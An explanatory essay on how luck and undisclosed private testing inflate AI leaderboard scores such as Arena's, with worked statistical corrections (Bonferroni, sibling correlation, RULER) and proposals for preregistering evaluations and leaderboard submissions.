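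An analyst should include every privately tested model released in a given period, however well it scored. Xu and colleagues point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that ranking models by score creates a bias at every position on a leaderboard, not only at the top. If the analyst studied only models that ranked first at launch, those models' scores would tend to fall even if each developer had submitted a single model. The analyst should also leave out models that their developers updated after release, since a change in quality could be mistaken for a change in luck.

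Arena has all the data for this test. Outsiders can identify which models to follow from the "preliminary" label, which Arena introduced in September 2025. Arena can also calculate scores from a chosen date. In July 2026, it updated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four boards to include only votes cast on or after 1 July.

Outsiders can attempt a rough version with the published leaderboard history if they know how many votes each score is based on. Suppose a model scores 1450 after 3,000 votes and 1444 after 6,000. The later score pools all the votes, so the new votes alone would give about 1438. The two periods therefore differ by about 12 points, twice the drop in the published score. This shortcut fails if Arena changes its method or adds old votes between the two dates, as it did in 2026.

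The test could settle part of the dispute between Arena and its auditors. Arena claims that private testing adds little to a score, and it could support this by publishing the average change in score after release, along with the number of models and votes.

### Whether a positive finding shows intent

If scores fell more after release than those in the comparison group, that would be good evidence that luck had inflated the launch scores, but it would not show that anyone meant to mislead. A developer that tests ten variants and releases the one users like best will get an inflated score even if it never thinks about its ranking.

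A log could provide stronger evidence if it showed that a developer had entered many near-identical copies of a model and published only the highest score, because entering such copies does little to improve a product. Even then, the copies might have an innocent purpose. Singh and colleagues, for example, entered two copies of one model to measure the noise in Arena's scores.

A gap in scores or a set of missing studies does not by itself establish intent. If a released model scores far below the version on the leaderboard, the cause may be a deliberate swap or a hosting mistake. A lopsided funnel plot cannot show whether researchers hid their disappointing studies or journals rejected them. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence of what people knew when they made the choice, such as internal messages or a written plan for deciding which variant to release.

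## Judging whether a published lead survives hidden testing

A reader of the public board can estimate how many hidden variants a developer would have to test before luck could plausibly explain its lead. The reader needs the scores of the two models being compared, the uncertainty in each score, and an assumption about how similar the hidden variants were.

### Dividing the lead by its standard error

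Suppose that Arena's leader has 1500 points with a 95% interval of ±8, and a rival from another company has 1488 ± 6. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard errors are about 4.1 and 3.1 points. Most of the votes for one model come from battles that did not involve the other, so the errors are nearly independent and their squares add:

standard error of the lead ≈ √(4.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 5.1 points

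The 12-point lead is 2.35 standard errors, a ratio called z. A one-sided 5% test requires z to be above 1.645, because if the two models were equally good, this one would lead by that much less than 5% of the time. The lead passes this test even though the two intervals overlap, so overlapping intervals are not enough to dismiss a lead.

When two models answer the same fixed set of questions, the gap between their scores depends only on the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. If the leader solved 40 of 500 tasks that its rival missed, and the rival solved 36 that the leader missed, the lead is four tasks, or 0.8 percentage points. Its standard error is about √(40 + 36), or 8.7 tasks, so z is only 0.46. Xu and colleagues found that the median increase in the top score on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 was also 0.8 points.

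A lead that fails this test needs no further analysis, because ordinary chance could explain it even if the developer tested only one model.

### Rosenthal's file-drawer number

In his 1979 paper, *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal considered an extreme case in which journals contain only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Since nobody can count the unpublished studies, he proposed calculating how many null results it would take to overturn the published conclusion.

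One way to combine k studies is to add up their z values and divide the total, S, by √k. Unpublished studies that found no effect on average would leave S unchanged but increase the number of studies. The combined result stops being significant when the number of unpublished studies exceeds

S² / 1.645² − k

Ten studies with a z of 1.5 each have z values that sum to 15 and a combined z of 4.7. The formula gives 73, so it would take 74 unpublished studies to overturn the result. Rosenthal suggested treating a finding as robust if the formula's result was above five times the number of studies plus ten. For ten studies the threshold is 60, so this finding would pass. *A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship between Self-Reported Presence and Anxiety* applied this rule to research on virtual-reality therapy.

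The weak point is the assumption that the unpublished studies average zero. They should average less than zero if researchers withhold disappointing results. Suppose that a treatment does nothing and researchers publish only studies with a z above 1. The published studies will have an average z of about 1.5, as in the example, and the unpublished ones will average −0.29. Only 21 unpublished studies, not 74, would then be needed to overturn the result.

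*Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* adds that different ways of calculating the number can give very different results. *Reverse‐Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* describes it as a quick robustness check that neither detects nor corrects for publication bias.

Rosenthal's formula also doesn't fit a leaderboard, where nobody averages the hidden results with the published one. The developer publishes the highest score, so each hidden variant matters because it was another chance to score high by luck. We can still adapt Rosenthal's question by asking how many hidden variants would make a lead unconvincing.

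### How many tries a lead can survive

If one try has probability p of producing a lead at least this large by luck, the probability that at least one of k tries does so is at most k × p. Under the Bonferroni correction, a standard method for multiple tests, the lead survives if k × p is no more than 5%.

| Lead, in standard errors | Chance of a lead this large in one try | Tries it survives |
|---|---|---|
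| 1.645 | 5% | 1 |
| 2.00 | 2.3% | 2 |
| 2.35 | 0.94% | 5 |
| 2.61 | 0.45% | 11 |
| 3.01 | 0.13% | 38 |
| 3.50 | 0.02% | 214 |

The number of tries includes the published model. The 12-point lead in the Arena example would survive if the developer had tested five variants but not if it had tested six. A slightly larger lead can survive many more tries, because larger errors are much rarer. Raising z from 2.61 to 3.01 increases the number of tries it can survive from 11 to 38.

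A reader can also assume how many variants a developer tested and calculate the lead needed to survive that much testing. For 27 variants, the number that Singh and colleagues counted for Meta, the lead must be at least 2.90 standard errors. If both models have 3,000 votes, that is 26 points, compared with 15 points for a developer that tested one model. If both have 1,000 votes, it is 45 points. These thresholds are well above the average boost that luck would give the best of 27 identical variants (13 points at 3,000 votes and 22 at 1,000), because the test must also allow for unusually good luck and for the rival's bad luck.

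If the published score includes votes cast after release, the test is stricter than it needs to be, because the developer could not have used those votes to choose which variant to publish.

A lead that survives is evidence that at least one of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival, though in principle that could be an unpublished variant. But Yang and Chen prove that the same threshold also limits the overall chance of wrongly endorsing the published model to 5%, provided the standard error is known exactly. A lead that fails the test may still be real, but luck could also explain it if the developer had that many tries.

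### When variants share their luck

The Bonferroni correction works however the variants are related, but it can be too strict. If a developer tests 27 copies of a model on the same questions, and the model always gives the same answers, all 27 copies get the same score and the developer has really had only one try. Real variants fall between exact copies and unrelated models. Their sibling correlation measures how closely their sampling errors move together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always match.

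Yang and Chen divide the luck in a score into three parts. The first affects every model on the board, such as an easy set of questions, and cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. The second affects all of one developer's variants, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. The third is specific to each variant, and only this part gives the developer extra chances at a lucky score.

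The calculation assumes that every variant is exactly as good as the rival. If none of the variants is truly better, this is the case in which a large lead is most likely, so a lead that survives here would survive in the others too. The probability that at least one of k variants leads by z standard errors or more is the average, over all values of H, of

1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k

H is the luck that all the variants' leads share, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from that curve falls below x, and r is the correlation between two variants' leads over the same rival. Once H is fixed, the remaining luck is independent for each variant, so raising Φ to the power k gives the probability that all k leads stay below z. Subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that at least one lead reaches z.

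The correlation r depends on the sibling correlation, ρw, and on the correlation between the variants' scores and the rival's, ρb:

r = 1 − (1 − ρw) / (2(1 − ρb))

On the board Yang and Chen studied, models from different developers had a correlation of about 0.5. In that case, r equals the sibling correlation.

The table shows the lead needed to survive 27 variants when ρb is 0.5. The last column gives the number of independent tries that would require the same lead.

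| Lowest sibling correlation | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.64 | 1 |

27 correlated variants can count as about 5 to 19 independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.86, the lead must be well above the 1.64 that a single model would need.

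The table uses the lowest correlation between any two variants because the average can understate the chance of a lucky lead. If a developer tests many near-copies of a model and one quite different variant, the average correlation will be high, but the different variant still gives the developer a separate chance of a lucky score. Replacing every correlation in the family with the lowest one can only raise the calculated chance of a lucky lead, so the test remains conservative. When Yang and Chen simulated selection within a family of eight public models, using the average correlation underestimated the chance of large lucky leads on one benchmark.

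### Which correlation to use

The correlation must be between the scores the leaderboard ranks, which can be very different from how often the variants agree on individual questions. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 maths problems. With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90. But the correlation between the variants' overall scores was only 0.46 when the two benchmarks were weighted equally, as they are on the leaderboard.

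GSM8K had less than a tenth of the questions, which made its score noisier, and it contributed 91% of the sampling variance in the overall score. The variants' results correlated at 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K, so the correlation between their overall scores was close to 0.40. Someone who used 0.90 instead would greatly underestimate the developer's chances of a lucky score.

The answer also depends on whether the claim is about similar questions in the same subjects or about a broader range of knowledge. In the first case, only the questions are treated as random draws, and the correlation is 0.46. In the second, MMLU's 57 subjects could also have been different, and the correlation rises to 0.92 because a change of subjects would raise or lower all the variants' scores together.

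Public models provide only a rough guide to the likely correlation. In 12 families of related models on the leaderboard, the lowest correlation within each family ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. In six groups that Yang and Chen trained themselves, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. The 0.72 came from a group trained on preferences between pairs of answers, a method that changed the models little. None of these families came from a leading company's private tests.

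Yang and Chen therefore plot a sensitivity curve instead of choosing one correlation. The curve shows the largest number of hidden variants a lead would survive at each assumed value of the lowest correlation. One such curve is for the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked downloadable models on six benchmarks. The model's lead was 2.61 standard errors.

| Lowest sibling correlation | Variants survived | Variants survived, stricter version |
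|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The stricter version allows for uncertainty in the lead's standard error and in the correlation with the rival. Both are estimated from data on the selected model, so selection may have distorted them too. The Bonferroni figure of 11 for the same lead does not allow for this uncertainty.

For this lead to survive 27 variants, the lowest correlation would have to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 in the stricter version. In all 18 families measured on comparable scores, the lowest correlation was below 0.85. The lead is fairly convincing if the developer tried five variants and unconvincing if it tried 27.

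Yang and Chen checked the method on the 12 public families by hiding all but the winner and simulating the selection 100,000 times. The formula never understated the chance of a lucky lead. In a similar check on the families they had trained, it understated that chance in one of 18 comparisons, because some variants' scores were much more or much less noisy than the rival's. An extended version that allowed for this difference fixed the problem.

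The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of candidates before seeing any results. If the developer used early scores to design later variants, the guarantee no longer applies. This is a serious limitation for Arena, which gives developers some of the conversations from private tests to help them improve their models.

### Most leads fail before any correction

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different developers on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was below 1.645 standard errors, so it lacked support even if nobody had tested hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

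Ranking nearly 400 models by score puts those with similar scores next to each other, so the gaps between neighbours are bound to be small. The board may still separate the first model from the 50th very well, but the audit shows that a one-place lead over a competitor usually means nothing.

The three leads that passed were 2.61, 3.26 and 1.81 standard errors. The lead of 3.26 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants, but the two models were too similar for the correlation method to apply at the assumed values. The lead of 1.81 is not significant under any correction once the developer has three tries. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model's lead of 3.01 standard errors remains significant with 27 variants under every correction in the main analysis.

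Yang and Chen also analysed 135,632 public Arena battles involving 52 models. Most gaps between neighbours near the top were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors. The gap between first and second place was 2.47 standard errors, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven tries but not for 27. Those two models were a preview and a finished product from the same company. Another gap near the top, of 3.9 standard errors, remained significant after every correction. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but its lead of 1.0 standard errors was not significant even without a correction.

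In the Arena data, the correlation between scores of models from the same company was close to zero. This is expected, because each model's score comes largely from its own battles, which have different prompts and voters. A developer who tests several similar models therefore gets nearly as many separate chances at a high score as one who tests dissimilar models.

Versions of the same model have a lot in common when they answer the same prompt. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive battles against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. One explanation is that the two answers share many quirks, so voters judge them on the few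 details that differ. If so, the random part of voters' judgements would have a correlation of at least 0.47. That correlation would carry over to the variants' scores only if Arena tested them on the same prompts.

The variants' leads over a rival are still correlated, because a lucky run for the rival lowers all of them. If the rival has about as many votes as each variant, the correlation r is 0.5, and the lead needed to survive 27 variants is 2.73 standard errors, compared with 2.90 under Bonferroni. If the rival is an established model with far more votes, luck has little effect on its score, and the threshold is close to 2.90. Bonferroni is therefore a good choice for Arena. The correlation method is more useful on benchmarks with fixed questions.

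### Correcting for luck among the visible models

The winner's curse raises the top score on a leaderboard through luck, even if no developer tests in private. Xu and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling. Their method is part of RULER, a report that subtracts the estimate from the scores and shows how uncertain each model's rank is.

RULER needs every model's result on every task. For SWE-bench Verified, the software drew 268 times at random from the 500 tasks, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 models on the tasks drawn. It did this 5,000 times. It draws fewer than 500 because small gaps in the original scores may be due to chance, and a smaller draw reduces the risk of mistaking them for real differences.

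Subtracting the 0.9 points of estimated luck leaves the two joint leaders at 78.3%. They came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, while the third-ranked model came first in 26.4%. For each model, RULER reports a range of ranks that covers at least 80% of the draws. Both leaders' ranges ran from first to sixth. The software groups neighbouring models into a tier if their ranges share at least one rank. The top tier contained 13 of the 173 models, because all 13 ranges included sixth place. With 95% ranges, it would contain 24.

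Small benchmarks need larger corrections. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks, the correction lowered the leader's score by 3.9 points, and 19 of 81 models shared the top tier. But a small correction doesn't guarantee a clear winner. On WildBench, which has 988 tasks, it lowered the leader's score by only 0.09 points, and the leader still shared the top tier with another model.

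Two checks suggest that the score correction works well on average. Xu and colleagues chose winners using half of the tasks, then rescored them on the other half. RULER reduced the average gap between the two scores from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21.

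RULER can overcorrect when one model is clearly better. In a simulation of two models whose true scores were 10 points apart, luck raised the winner's score by less than 0.01 points on average, but RULER subtracted 0.18 points.

RULER can't correct for hidden variants, because their results aren't in the data. If a developer tests 27 variants and submits one, RULER treats that model as if it were the only one tested. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting can add bias that RULER doesn't address. A model in the top tier may therefore be there because of private testing.

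### Rankings that depend on a few votes

A close ranking can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their software estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores.

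Removing two votes (0.003%) from a set of 57,477 Arena votes swapped the models in first and second place, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the version originally in second place had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a similar method on the same number of votes and changed the leader by removing five of them or reversing three.

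These results describe the worst case, in which the removed votes are chosen to change the ranking. When Huang and colleagues instead removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Rankings outside AI can also be sensitive, and removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in a ranking based on NBA results.

The finding mostly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied. Over 3,000 battles, chance alone typically changes a model's number of wins by about 27, so a lead that depends on two votes is far below one standard error. Dividing the lead by its standard error would already have shown that it could easily be due to chance.

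Rankings that take uncertainty into account are harder to overturn. When Huang and colleagues ranked models by their confidence intervals, they had to remove 29 votes to change the top group. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that putting one model clearly above another took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as swapping their scores. The method is most useful for finding votes to inspect. It offers no evidence about hidden variants, since a developer can have a near-tied model without having tested other variants.

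### The missing number

None of these methods can estimate how many variants a developer tested. The figure of 27 covers Meta's testing on one platform before one launch, and Yang and Chen assume the same number when they analyse other boards.

Public submission counts are a poor guide to how many variants of a model a developer tested. The Open LLM Leaderboard's records list 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organisations, an average of six each, and 3.2% of the organisations submitted at least 27 models. These totals cover many unrelated projects and leave out private tests. Developers named the base model in only 16.2% of the records, so it is usually impossible to tell which submissions were variants of the same model.

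Arena could show how many variants each developer tested on it by publishing a submission log. Variants are harder to count on a benchmark with public questions, because a developer can run it on its own computers as often as it likes before submitting anything. The leaderboard's operator then has to rely on the developer to disclose the number.

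## Registering an AI evaluation before it is run

Preregistration means recording a study's question, method and analysis, with a date, before anyone knows the results. A developer that preregisters how many variants it will test can still test 27, but readers can then allow for all of them and notice if any scores are missing.

### What evaluators fix before testing

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. It has six phases, and registration comes at the end of the third.

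| Phase | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|
| 1. Goals | State the purpose, the system under test and what would count as success |
| 2. Design | Choose the method, the data and the analysis, and justify each choice |
| 3. Plan | Set a timetable and budget, then submit the plan to a repository that dates it |
| 4. Data collection | Run pilot tests, then the full test |
| 5. Analysis | Carry out the planned analysis, then any extra checks |
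| 6. Review | Draw conclusions and file a final report beside the plan, explaining every deviation |

Evaluators may still change their plan after registering it. For example, if a pilot test shows that an instruction is ambiguous, they correct it and record the change and the reason. The registered version stays unchanged, so readers can compare it with the final report.

The evaluators can publish the plan or share it only with chosen reviewers. Carro and colleagues see an advantage in publishing it, because outside experts can then ask for changes that a team would find hard to make if it had secretly finished its study.

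One of the paper's six use cases is a fictional comparison of two face recognition systems. Police use system A to search recordings from airports and stations, and the authorities want to know whether the newer system B is better. The evaluators fix these points before testing:

- They will report whether B is significantly better, significantly worse or no different on each measure. Someone else will decide whether to replace A.
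- They will use 1,000 hours of the past year's recordings from randomly chosen sites, at one snapshot a second. They rule out public benchmarks, which may be contaminated and don't resemble a busy station.
- They will search for 1,500 people, ten from each of 150 groups defined by gender, age and race.
- Both systems will run with their default settings, and nobody may tune them.
- They will calculate five measures of accuracy for each system, overall and for each group, with an error below 1%.

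The team writes the plan in the first of 18 weeks, then spends two weeks collecting comments from the police, transport authorities, civil rights organisations and other experts.

Those two weeks would be worthwhile, because ten people per group are too few for an error below 1%. Suppose a system can recognise 90% of people and consistently misses the rest. The standard error for a group of ten is then √(0.9 × 0.1/10), or 9.5 percentage points, however many hours of video the team uses. A reviewer could point this out before anyone requested recordings. The reviewer might also notice that the plan lists 360,000 snapshots, when 1,000 hours contain 3.6 million seconds.

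The use cases illustrate the protocol but don't test whether it works. Five fit existing studies into the six phases after the fact, and the sixth is fictional. Carro and colleagues also advise against using the protocol for purely exploratory work, very short deadlines or routine tests with settled methods. Arena's scoring is routine in this sense, so a developer's plan for Arena can be short and cover only the decisions the developer makes.

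### Choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust until an experiment gives the desired result. It covers experiments that treat AI models like participants in a psychology study, but most of the choices also arise in other tests. The table groups the main choices and shows what to register for each.

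| Choice | How a researcher could misuse it | What to register |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Test six models and report the three that behaved as expected | The exact version of every model, all of which the researcher must report |
| Prompt | Reword it until the expected answer appears | The full text, and how many earlier drafts the researcher tried |
| Settings | Change how random the answers are, or let the model write for longer | Every value, including limits on length and retries |
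| Refusals and faulty answers | Drop, retry or count them, whichever helps | One rule for all of them |
| Redesign | Make the tasks easier or harder after a disappointing run | The result that would trigger a change, and what the change would be |

A redesign rule can be specific. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher will add 500 tokens of context (a few hundred words) if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%.

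To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions. On a scale where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. A researcher could have picked versions that showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. The result from a single version may therefore be a poor guide to the others. The range doesn't show how far off a typical researcher's result would be, because some of it must come from sampling error and from real differences between models.

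Developers control fewer of these choices on Arena, but they still choose the model, its settings and its system prompt (the instructions it receives before each conversation). The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick showed how much a customised model can differ from the public one.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. They don't cover benchmarks or leaderboards, but several would be useful there too. Researchers should register one primary outcome and, if they change it, report results for both the old and the new one. They should keep the same scoring criteria throughout, and set numerical thresholds in advance for pausing or stopping the study.

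The face recognition plan has no primary outcome. It compares the two systems on five measures in each of 150 groups, which makes 750 comparisons. If the systems were equally good, the team would expect about 37 significant differences by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The guidelines recommend a threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which would reduce this to about four.

The guidelines also grade studies by how far outsiders can check them. At the lowest level, researchers say whether they preregistered. At the second, they share the plan, and at the third, an independent party confirms that the plan was complete and dated before data collection. At the fourth, other people repeat the work. These levels are sensible, but according to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

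### An example plan for a leaderboard submission

The plan below is for an invented model, Heron 3.

| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 January 2027, before any variant enters Arena |
| Model identity | Eight fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a fingerprint of its weights file |
| Settings | Attached system prompt and settings, identical for all eight variants and the public release |
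| Earlier tests | 14 versions tested in-house on 500 prompts; none tested on Arena |
| Number of variants | Eight, all entered on the same day, with no replacements |
| Primary score | Arena's overall text ranking |
| Stopping rule | Each variant stops at 3,000 votes; the developer sees no scores until all eight have finished |
| Rule for choosing the released variant | The highest score, unless the runner-up is within 5 points and cheaper to run |
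| Scores to publish | All eight private scores within 30 days of the last vote, even if the developer releases nothing |
| Headline score | The released model's score from its first 3,000 votes after release |
| Deviations | A dated list, published with the scores |

Arena would have to agree to parts of this plan, since its current rules guarantee only 1,000 votes per private test. It would also have to hold back the scores until every variant had finished testing and calculate a separate score from the votes cast after release.

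The choice of when to stop collecting votes can inflate a score even if the developer tests only one variant. Suppose a developer stops at 1,000 votes if the score is above the model's true score, and otherwise collects another 1,000. In the half of cases where it stops early, the score is too high by 8.8 points on average. In the other half, the first score is too low by 8.8 points on average, and the extra votes halve the error to 4.4. The average published score is therefore (8.8 − 4.4)/2, or 2.2 points, too high. Developers don't know their model's true score exactly, but one with a good forecast of it could gain nearly as much.

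Publishing all eight scores lets readers estimate how much luck helped the winner. Suppose the scores are 1462, 1455, 1451, 1448, 1444, 1440, 1433 and 1427. The runner-up is 7 points behind, so under the rule the developer must release the variant that scored 1462. The scores average 1445, with a variance of 133. At 3,000 votes, sampling error accounts for about 40 of that variance, or 30%. Luck therefore explains roughly 5 of the winner's 17-point lead over the average, and its score from fresh votes should be around 1457. Eight scores give only a rough estimate of the variance, but readers no longer have to assume how much the variants differ.

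The headline score needs no correction for the number of variants, because it uses only votes cast after release. If the developer had instead advertised the score of 1462, a reader could have seen from the plan that it was the highest of eight scores.

The list of deviations might include a server fault that took one variant offline for two days, so that it reached 3,000 votes later than the others. Readers could then judge whether a different mix of visitors might have affected its score.

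### Committing to a secret plan

A developer that doesn't want rivals to read its plan before a launch can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, and a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to work out a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

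The developer would use it as follows:

1. Write the plan and add a long random string at the end.
2. Calculate the hash and post it on a public registry that records the date.
3. Run the tests.
4. Publish the plan, including the random string. Anyone can now calculate the hash and check that it matches.

Without the random string, rivals who knew the whole plan except the number of variants could hash a version for every number from 1 to 100 and see which hash matched.

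Some registries can also keep a plan private until a chosen date. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four studies of a language model and the software around it, used both methods for its fourth study. The researchers registered the plan privately on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, in November 2026 and gave the plan's SHA-256 hash in the paper. They opened the registration when they posted the results. A private registration is simpler, but the developer has to trust the registry with the plan.

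A matching hash shows that the plan existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but it doesn't rule out that testing had already begun by then. A developer could also post hashes of 20 different plans and reveal only the one that best fitted the results, which would be selective submission of plans instead of models. To prevent this, the registry should list every hash under the developer's name, and readers should treat each hash whose plan is not revealed as a missing result.

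### Checking registered evaluations

Several research teams preregistered AI evaluations in 2026, and their papers show what a reader needs to check.

The most basic check is whether someone independent can confirm the registration date. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the researchers state that they hashed their predictions before the experiments but kept the records in their own repository. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their predictions, prompts and pass marks in a version-control system before testing three leading models. They argue that any tampering would be visible in the file's history. This is true only if someone else holds an earlier copy, because the owner of a repository can rewrite its history. Their rule of never editing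 the registered file, even if a criterion turns out to be flawed, is a good one.

Readers should also check what researchers already knew when they registered. Before registering the study in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), the researchers had seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks, and they disclosed this in the registration. They later reported missing a registered target for agreement between raters.

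The file on the registry may not be the final plan. For *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), the researchers uploaded an old draft by mistake, and the registry doesn't allow corrections. The draft specified 1,440 runs, but the final plan specified 960. Someone who looked only at the registry would think a third of the runs were missing. The researchers explained the error and posted the final plan separately.

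Comparing the plan with the report item by item is the most informative check. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table that does this. The researchers had planned to apply a detailed scoring method to all 3,600 responses in the main study and to exclude pilot data. They instead scored 245 of those responses and added 540 from a pilot. They also replaced one statistical test with a description and skipped a planned check on the scoring. These are large departures, and they weaken the results that depend on them. Without the registered plan, readers would have had no reason to expect more than the 785 scores reported.

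Preregistration can also make a finding of no difference more convincing. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras used registered hypotheses and 62,808 observations to test whether six leading models behave less safely inside scaffolds, the software that lets a model work through a task in several steps. Two of the three scaffolds changed the rate of safe answers by less than one percentage point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points, but 40% to 89% of that drop came from the scaffold disrupting the test's format. The models' safety rankings also reversed from one benchmark to another. A developer that chose its benchmark after seeing the results could therefore present its model as one of the safest even if it ranked among the least safe on another benchmark.

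Some plans require more than one passing test. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat groups of people fairly, counts a hypothesis as supported only if it passes in two registered runs. With a 5% threshold, a chance result would pass both runs once in 400 times if their errors were independent. The errors may not be independent, because reusing the same questions also repeats any luck in choosing them.

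Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also uses preregistration. But no major developer appears to have publicly registered a leaderboard submission. The examples show that preregistration is practical for AI evaluations and that it exposes changes of plan. It is not known whether preregistration makes the results more accurate, because nobody has compared these evaluations with similar unregistered ones.

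### Objections to preregistration

Developers improve a model by repeatedly testing and changing it, so they can't plan everything at the start. Carro and colleagues reply that developers can still explore after registering a plan, and that the plan shows which decisions came later. They suggest specifying in advance which tests will track progress and which are for the finished model. On Arena, a developer could experiment freely, record how many rounds it had run, and then register the final round. This answers most of the objection if the published score uses only new votes, although the developer can still use the earlier rounds to tailor the model to Arena voters' tastes.

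Another objection is that AI tests are too cheap for preregistration to work. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt its benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Anyone could run the test privately, see what works and then register it. Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can try so many versions. In the paper's template, researchers are therefore asked to report how many prompts and models they tried in pilots and to confirm that data collection has not begun. This should help honest researchers who might otherwise forget or play down their pilots, but it does not prevent deliberately false answers.

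A better safeguard is to register a test that nobody can run yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026, they registered their final method for unreleased models from four companies, with rules for which models would qualify. They ran the main test on the first to qualify, xAI's Grok 4.20, and used five later models to check whether the result lasted. A developer can't do this with its own model because it already has the model. But a score based on votes cast after release gives similar protection, because those votes don't exist yet.

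Publishing code doesn't replace registration, although some people think it is enough because anyone can then rerun the test. Vaccaro points out that it makes only the final version repeatable and leaves out the versions that the researchers abandoned. It also wouldn't help on Arena, where outsiders can't rerun a test.

Plans can also reveal dangerous or commercially valuable information. A hash or a private registration keeps a plan secret until the results come out, but some plans must stay secret even after that. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post, adds that a registered study that never appears could hint at a dangerous finding. A vague title would reveal less, but readers would know only that a study was missing. When details must stay secret, a trusted reviewer needs to see both the plan and the results and confirm publicly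 that they match.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has to register. The forum post concludes that a registry for AI safety experiments is probably not worth the effort, because it would need wide support and researchers have little reason to write up failures. It suggests small grants for writing up failures instead. Grants might help academics, but they wouldn't persuade a company about to launch a model. A developer that registered alone would publish eight scores, some of them poor, while its rivals published only their best. Drug companies were slow to register trials until journals made it a condition of publication, and leaderboard operators could set a similar condition.

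## Rules for running a leaderboard

A leaderboard's operator can refuse to list a model, just as a medical journal can refuse to publish an unregistered trial. The operator can use this power to enforce rules that reduce the role of luck in published scores, discourage variants that suit the site's voters better than they suit other users, or discourage the withholding of results. Most rules help with only one of these problems.

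### What Arena requires

Arena's April 2026 rules are much stricter for public models than for unreleased ones. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once voting has begun, but a developer may withdraw a private variant or leave its score unpublished.

The rule for public models works like trial registration, because the developer commits before knowing the result. Arena could extend this to private testing. Developers would experiment as they do now, then name the variant they intend to release and enter it in a final test they can't stop.

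Arena labels a privately tested model's score preliminary after release, but the label is weak protection against luck. The rules don't specify how many new votes are enough, or whether the old ones still count. If the old votes do count, the best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would need about 16,000 new votes before luck's expected contribution to its score fell from 12.7 points to 2. A score based only on new votes would avoid this inflation but would be imprecise for the first few thousand votes.

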